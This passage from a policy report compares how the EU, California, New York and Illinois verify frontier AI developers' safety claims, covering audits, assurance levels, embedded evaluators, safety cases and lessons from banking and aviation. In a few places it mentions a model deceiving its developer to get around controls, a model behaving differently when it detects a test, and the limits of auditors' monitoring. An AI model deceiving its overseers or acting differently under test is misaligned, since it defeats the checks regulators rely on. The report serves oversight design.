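| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the Illinois deadline, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and Illinois has a similar rule, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*.

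Sources disagree about New York's penalties. BillTrack50 (2026) gives the amounts in the table, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. BillTrack50's higher figure for repeated violations seems more likely to be correct, because Illinois modelled its law on New York's and has the same scale of penalties.

A short reporting deadline is useful only if the incident has to be reported. In California, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the EU Code lists such a theft without that condition. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and presumably cost far less than $1 billion, might not be reportable in California either. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception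 and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's duty to report would therefore depend on whether its agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than on the break-in itself.

California does better on models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois also requires regular summaries, but the EU Code requires a Model Report only when a model reaches the market.

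California's emergency office has no power under SB 53 to test a model, so the state relies heavily on insiders to reveal when a published summary is wrong. The statute protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. MultiState reports that New York's final law has no such whistleblower protections.

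New York has the regulator most like the AI Office. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will have broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Davis Polk adds that the Attorney General can enforce certain duties. The department's new office could use its rules to ask for more precise frameworks, which would reduce the advantage of vague wording. Large developers will pay for the office through assessments, so its budget will depend less on general state funds.

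### What Illinois adds

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for how the results are reported, retained and published, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law.

An audit of compliance is different from a test of a model. An evaluator under the EU Code tests whether a model can, for example, help someone attack a power grid. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company did what its framework and the statute require. If a company promises one week of testing in its framework, the auditor can confirm that the tests lasted a week even if a competent tester would need four. The EU Code requires outside tests before many releases but no annual outside audit of the whole company.

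Audits could still make vague promises less attractive. An auditor can't check "appropriate testing" without deciding what is appropriate, so an honest one would have to ask the company for a standard or report that the commitment is too vague to check. If the published results included that finding, outsiders would learn which parts of a framework commit the company to little. A lenient auditor could instead accept the company's interpretation and report full compliance.

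Illinois may struggle to find enough good auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the law requires audits by a profession that doesn't yet exist. AI auditors mostly lack the shared standards and licences that financial auditors have.

### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that could help create a profession of AI auditors, though neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risk. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these organisations by 1 January 2028, and procedures for suspending those that don't meet them. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers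 from competing AI companies.

An organisation can charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, as long as they don't depend on the result. It must also be independent of that company in its operations and management, a condition that closely resembles the EU Code's. An audit under these standards is relevant evidence in a later lawsuit over harm from an AI model, which gives developers some reason to commission one voluntarily, but it doesn't decide the case.

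The other law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, so a company that withholds its test logs should expect the report to disclose the gap. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

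An auditor registers by submitting information about its services, standards and methods. Registration doesn't test the auditor's competence, and the state makes clear that listing an auditor isn't an endorsement. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor, but only after someone notices poor work. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's standards.

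Legislators also weakened a restriction on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating the day after it ends.

Illinois' audit duty begins on the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due, and a year before the registry must open. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have little official guidance from California, though Illinois could adopt California's criteria later.

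### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

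The accord extends the idea of an outside auditor to companies nationwide, including Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code. But a signatory can abandon it without a legal penalty, so it is a much weaker check than Illinois' audit duty. The accord could still have some legal effect through state law. If a large developer falsely claimed in public that its external auditor had approved its risk controls, California's Attorney General could treat the claim as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

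### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress could override all of these state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration has since tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law can implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's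 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure can affect state laws without a court ruling. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill with much the same core as California's law. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

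The most relevant proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. A draft they circulated a month earlier would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the July bill would stop states from adding their own rules on how developers disclose risks, report incidents or undergo outside audits. The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly cover those three subjects. In November, Trahan proposed a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep more protective laws.

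Illinois's audit requirement would probably survive under that approach if the federal minimum required no audits. Other comparisons would be harder. If a state law set a shorter reporting deadline than the federal minimum but covered fewer incidents, somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall.

Supporters of a single national law argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. This is a weak objection to the three frontier laws, because they share most of their definitions and reserve the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger if each state began to require its own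 audit or framework format. Doug Fiefia, the author of the Utah bill, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in opposing a three-year freeze.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may still act faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

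### The EU and the three states compared

| Decision | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The Code fixes four risks, and the provider decides which others are systemic | The statutes define catastrophic risk |
| Evaluation | The provider chooses tests that are at least state-of-the-art | The developer chooses its tests and publishes summaries |
| Acceptance | The provider sets and justifies its criteria, and can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable | The developer publishes its own thresholds, with no general duty to find the risk acceptable |
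| Mitigation | Safeguards must withstand attack, and the Code sets minimum security objectives | The developer describes its safeguards and must follow its description |
| Verification | The AI Office can demand documents and test models, and many releases need outside tests | The state can penalise a breach of the framework; New York adds a specialist office, and Illinois an annual audit |

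## What would make verification sufficient

The laws of the EU and the three American states all let someone check a developer's work, but none specifies how much checking is enough. How much is enough depends on what the checker needs to find out.

### What a checker has to establish

Take once more the invented provider, which reports that its model solved 38% of a set of hacking tasks and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before relying on that report, the AI Office or an auditor would need to establish that:

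- the reported facts are true, so the model really did solve 38% of the tasks and is the same version the provider later released;
- the method was sound, so the tasks resemble real attacks and the testers brought out the model's full ability;
- the judgement was defensible, so a competent provider could have accepted the remaining risk on this evidence;
- the provider did what it said, such as testing for four weeks and keeping its filter on after release.

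| What the checker must establish | What documents can show | What else the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are true | Whether the provider's papers contradict each other | Access to the model, to repeat some of the tests |
| The method was sound | Visible flaws, such as too few tasks | Testers who can try to get a higher score |
| The judgement was defensible | Nearly everything, if the facts and method hold up | Expertise in the risk |
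| The provider did what it said | Whatever the logs and minutes recorded | Interviews, inspections or continuous monitoring |

Document review alone can mostly settle whether the judgement was defensible. Without running the model, a reader can calculate that a 5-point safety margin is too small for a 100-task test. But the reader has to take the reported 38% on trust. If the testers gave the model a badly configured web browser, they probably didn't notice, so no document will mention it.

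A checker can also assess everything it examines correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might examine the flagship chatbot while a riskier version with more tools goes to a few selected customers. The provider might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or the public service might be secure while the servers that store the weights are not.

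### Minimum results set by a regulator

A regulator can stop a provider from choosing a convenient test by setting the test itself. Banking regulators have experience with both arrangements. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners bear the first losses. Riskier loans require more capital. Under Basel II, an international standard that took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could estimate the risk of their loans with their own models once a supervisor had approved the models. Like an AI provider under the Code, the bank measured the risk that determined what requirements it had to meet.

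Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened next. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had loans under both the old and new approaches. The bank estimated the borrower's chance of default for both groups of loans, but a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed only for loans already under the new approach.

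Many firms borrowed from two banks at once, with one loan for which the bank's estimate of default risk affected its required capital and one for which it didn't. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year, so their estimates should have been about equal. Instead, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected required capital, which reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

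The estimates were also too low. Between 2008 and 2012, banks estimated an average default risk of 1.8% for loans under the new approach, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. If the banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

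Banks underestimated defaults most when they had most to gain, for instance when they were short of capital. They also underestimated more under the version of the rules that gave them more discretion. Behn and colleagues don't think this was outright fraud, and they found no sign that banks lowered the estimates for existing loans when the rules changed. But banks underestimated defaults more for loans issued in the year after the change than for those issued in the year before. Behn and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, and they didn't weigh the harm against benefits such as additional lending.

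The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. A supervisor who checked only the quality of the method could therefore have approved a model whose estimates were consistently too low. Somebody had to compare the estimates with the outcomes to find the bias.

Closer supervision of banks' models helped, but not enough to remove large unexplained differences between banks. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank reviewed the models between 2016 and 2021 and made more than 5,000 findings. As a result, banks had to add about €275 billion to their risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate required capital.

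The next standard, Basel III, therefore includes an output floor. A bank can still use its own models, but the total can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank's own models give 76 and the standard method gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5, so the bank must use that instead of 76.

The AI Office could do something similar with tests. Suppose it required every provider to run a common set of hacking tasks and to treat the result of its own test as no lower than 72.5% of its score on the common tasks. If the invented provider's model solved 64% of the common tasks, the floor would be 46.4%, which is higher than the 43% from the provider's own test. Adding the provider's 5-point margin gives 51.4%, which is above its 50% tier. The 72.5% figure has no special meaning for AI, so the office would have to work out a suitable one.

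The main objection is that a standard test would be premature. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, and a provider can train its model for a test it knows in advance. A floor is less vulnerable to this objection than a single compulsory test, because the provider can still use better methods and the common result matters only if it is much worse than the provider's own. The office could also keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, but it would still need to be fairly sure that a high score indicates danger.

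A number is also an easy target for lobbying. The EU is phasing in the output floor from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, but some exceptions last until 2032 and could continue until 2036. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that banks' risk charges would rise by an average of 8% by 2033. The Commission asked in 2026 whether it should revise the floor, and banks have lobbied to weaken it. According to *Rewriting the output floor* (2026), making the temporary exceptions permanent would give banks the largest reduction.

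Eurofi (2026) reports that the UK will apply its version of Basel III from January 2027, with the full floor by 2030. American regulators have proposed abolishing most internal models for the largest banks, though Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* estimates that the package would also reduce the capital those banks need by up to 4.8%. Even if nothing changes, the full floor will arrive 23 years after German banks began using their own models, which is too long for AI regulators to wait to correct a similar mistake.

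The comparison with banking is weakest on outcome data. Firms default every year, and the German data for 2008 alone covered 66,045 lending relationships at the 45 banks. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks on power grids. A regulator could therefore set a minimum for measured capability, but not yet for the risk itself. Hacker and colleagues add that financial markets have relatively well-defined rules and measures of capital, while AI systems contain parts that outsiders can't see and feedback loops that are hard to predict.

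But the AI Office could copy the design of the German study by having two teams test the same model and letting only one result count towards the release decision. If the results that counted were consistently lower than the others across many models, the office would have evidence of bias without knowing how dangerous any of them was.

### Certification by the company's own staff

A regulator with few experts could instead rely on the provider's employees to certify a model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this with aircraft. It authorizes Boeing's own engineers to check parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. It does so because, as with AI, the company's engineers know the product far better than the regulator's do, and the regulator couldn't hire enough people to repeat their work.

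Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from a single sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Information about the software had reached different FAA teams in fragments. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegation programme.

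According to the US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the test but didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

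These employees had the skill to judge the method and access to the facts, but the flow of information from them to the regulator failed. An AI provider's staff would be in much the same position if a worrying test result threatened a launch.

Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that American commercial aviation became extremely safe while relying on it. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but tightened it in a December 2020 law. The FAA must now approve individual delegates, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with their work. The EU could similarly require a provider's head of assurance to report serious doubts directly to the AI Office, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. Under the Code, that person normally reports to the board or another independent body.

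Delegating certification to company employees would be riskier for AI than for aircraft. A Boeing engineer can check a part against detailed public rules that Boeing didn't write, while an AI provider's employee would often be certifying that a model meets the company's own criteria. Regulators can also ground a fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. In-house certification could still be useful for narrow facts, such as which version of a model the company tested, if the certifier were personally responsible for a false statement.

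### Annual audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act already requires each very large online platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform met many duties, including those to properly assess and reduce its systemic risks. Auditors can't charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The platform must publish the audit report and explain its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

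Most platforms published their first audit reports in late November 2024, and a second round followed a year later. Although the platforms paid for their own audits, several major ones, including X, received a negative overall opinion in the first round. But a single breach is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a small gap in a platform's paperwork can lead to the same opinion as a serious failure to control a risk.

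The audits are less convincing on systemic risk. Under the Commission's auditing rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject them, but the law offers few alternatives. An auditor can easily check whether a complaints form exists, but nobody has defined how much harm to elections is acceptable, so the auditor tends to check whether the platform followed a reasonable process. Hacker and colleagues cite research on what they call a convergence problem, in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists all use legitimate methods to identify systemic risks but can get incompatible results, with no principled way for platforms or regulators to choose between them.

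Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion about duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, since a private firm has little to gain from contradicting a regulator, but it left gaps in the audits on some of the most disputed questions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, but it had opened that case two years earlier, before any of these audits existed, so the audits did not prompt it.

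Critics worry that auditors will become too close to the companies that choose them, and that large accountancy firms will reduce a hard technical question to a checklist. The limits on fees and length of service reduce the first danger. Publishing audit reports also helps, because researchers can compare how strictly different auditors treat the same duty. But neither safeguard supplies the missing benchmarks, which auditors of AI providers would need even more, because most of a provider's important duties under the Code are difficult to audit.

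Annual audits also suit platforms better than AI models. A platform operates continuously, and its auditor can examine complaints and usage data from the past year. A provider that releases four models a year could have three of them on the market before the next audit begins. Illinois' annual audits will have this problem too, so they can complement pre-release tests, such as those the Code requires, but can't replace them.

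### How much assurance an audit gives

A favourable audit can mean that someone spent a few weeks reading the company's documents, or that a team with full access found no problems in three years. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
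|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Careless work and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion |
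| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, so the audit can't establish that they are true. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. This begins to answer all four of a checker's questions, but only for the areas in the sample.

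The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors can't yet carry out the two higher levels, but the paper suggests that with enough investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year. Several contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but they are open about what each level would miss.

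Cost is a weak objection to AAL-2 for the largest providers. A $1 million audit would cost a company 0.005% of its revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, and 0.2% if it is $500 million. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle, because spending more can't quickly fix it.

A better objection is that an auditor with full access could leak a training method worth far more than the audit, or expose the model's weights to theft. To reduce these risks, auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored computers, or divide the work so that nobody sees everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but so far only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

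Labelling audits in this way would be useful even before the higher levels are possible. If a provider says that auditors approved its safety work, customers could tell from an "AAL-1" label that the auditors relied mostly on what the company told them. The AI Office could ask for the same labelling on every outside report that accompanies a Model Report.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

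On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

An embedded evaluator can see decisions as the provider makes them. If the safety team asks for two more weeks of testing and the head of research refuses, the evaluator might be in the meeting, while an annual auditor would see only edited minutes. Embedding is therefore especially good for checking whether a provider does what it says. It also gives employees with doubts someone independent to talk to.

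METR's study of Anthropic is the best public example of this kind of access so far, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The study began a month before Amodei's offer, so it is better evidence of what such access can achieve than of whether Anthropic has kept its new promise. METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation, but before Altman's pledge. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published permanent terms for embedded evaluators, such as who chooses them, what they may report to a regulator and whether the company can end their access.

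Those terms matter because people who work alongside a company's staff can come to share their outlook. American bank regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks. In 2014, the press published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. One remedy is to rotate inspectors regularly, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by limiting how long each resident inspector may stay at the same nuclear plant.

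Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also have legal authority. A company that gives an evaluator access voluntarily can withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. The AI Office could reduce this risk by treating a sudden withdrawal as a reason to send an information request or begin its own evaluation. Giving evaluators the right to send unredacted findings to the office would help even more.

### Safety cases

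A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not materially help criminals attack power grids", and divides it into smaller, testable claims. The provider might argue that the model can't find flaws in industrial software, that a filter blocks anyone who asks the model to find them, and that the company would notice repeated attempts within an hour. A reader can then see what follows if one of these smaller claims is false.

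*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make that an advanced AI system is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it would behave well even if it could cause one, or a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models become more capable. The developer then has to rely on its safeguards or on the model's behaviour, which are harder to verify.

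The Model Report already has some features of a safety case, since the provider must justify accepting the risk and name conditions under which its reasoning would fail. But the Code doesn't require the provider to connect each claim to a particular piece of evidence. This requirement would add little work and would help the AI Office find the claims on which a release depends.

Britain has used safety cases in dangerous industries for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case and have the regulator accept it. This gives the regulator a chance to stop an unsafe operation before it starts. The AI Office receives a Model Report but has no duty to approve it before the developer releases the model.

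A safety case can also be worthless. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The company had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, signed off the work when it shouldn't have.

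The main danger for AI companies, too, is that people who set out to argue for safety will look for supporting evidence, and that readers can miss a weak assumption in a long, well-organised document. One remedy is to pay a separate team to write the best possible case against release and to send both documents to the regulator. The board would then have to answer specific objections instead of approving a single argument.

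A convincing safety case is also harder to build for an AI model than for an oil platform. An engineer can test a valve thousands of times and estimate how often it fails, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. A safety case can show where this uncertainty enters the argument but can't remove it.

### A realistic standard for the AI Office

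The AI Office can find out whether a provider's test results are reliable by checking a random sample, without repeating every test. Suppose a provider submits 200 test results, 20 of which are wrong. If the office checks 20 at random against the original logs, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the errors. It could then repeat a few of the tests on the model itself, in case the logs are wrong as well. A small team could do this for every major release, as long as the provider can't predict which results the team will choose.

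For a model well below every risk tier, this sampling and a careful reading of the Model Report would probably be enough. When a provider can justify a release only by relying on safeguards, the office should also seek something close to AAL-2: outside testers who can attack the safeguards, interviews with the provider's staff, and proof that customers are using the version the testers examined. A common test with secret tasks would give the office a result that doesn't depend on the provider's choices.

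The office can also act on its findings, which most other public bodies that evaluate AI cannot do. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they identified had the power to act on their findings, and only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. If a body without this power discovers that a provider's claim is false, it still has to rely on the provider to correct it.

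Even AAL-2 would not reliably expose a company that hid a model or falsified its records, and no auditor can yet offer the higher levels that might. Until one can, the office will sometimes have to rely partly on the provider's honesty when it decides about a very dangerous model. In those cases, it could reasonably require a larger safety margin and let the provider reduce that margin by giving outsiders deeper access.
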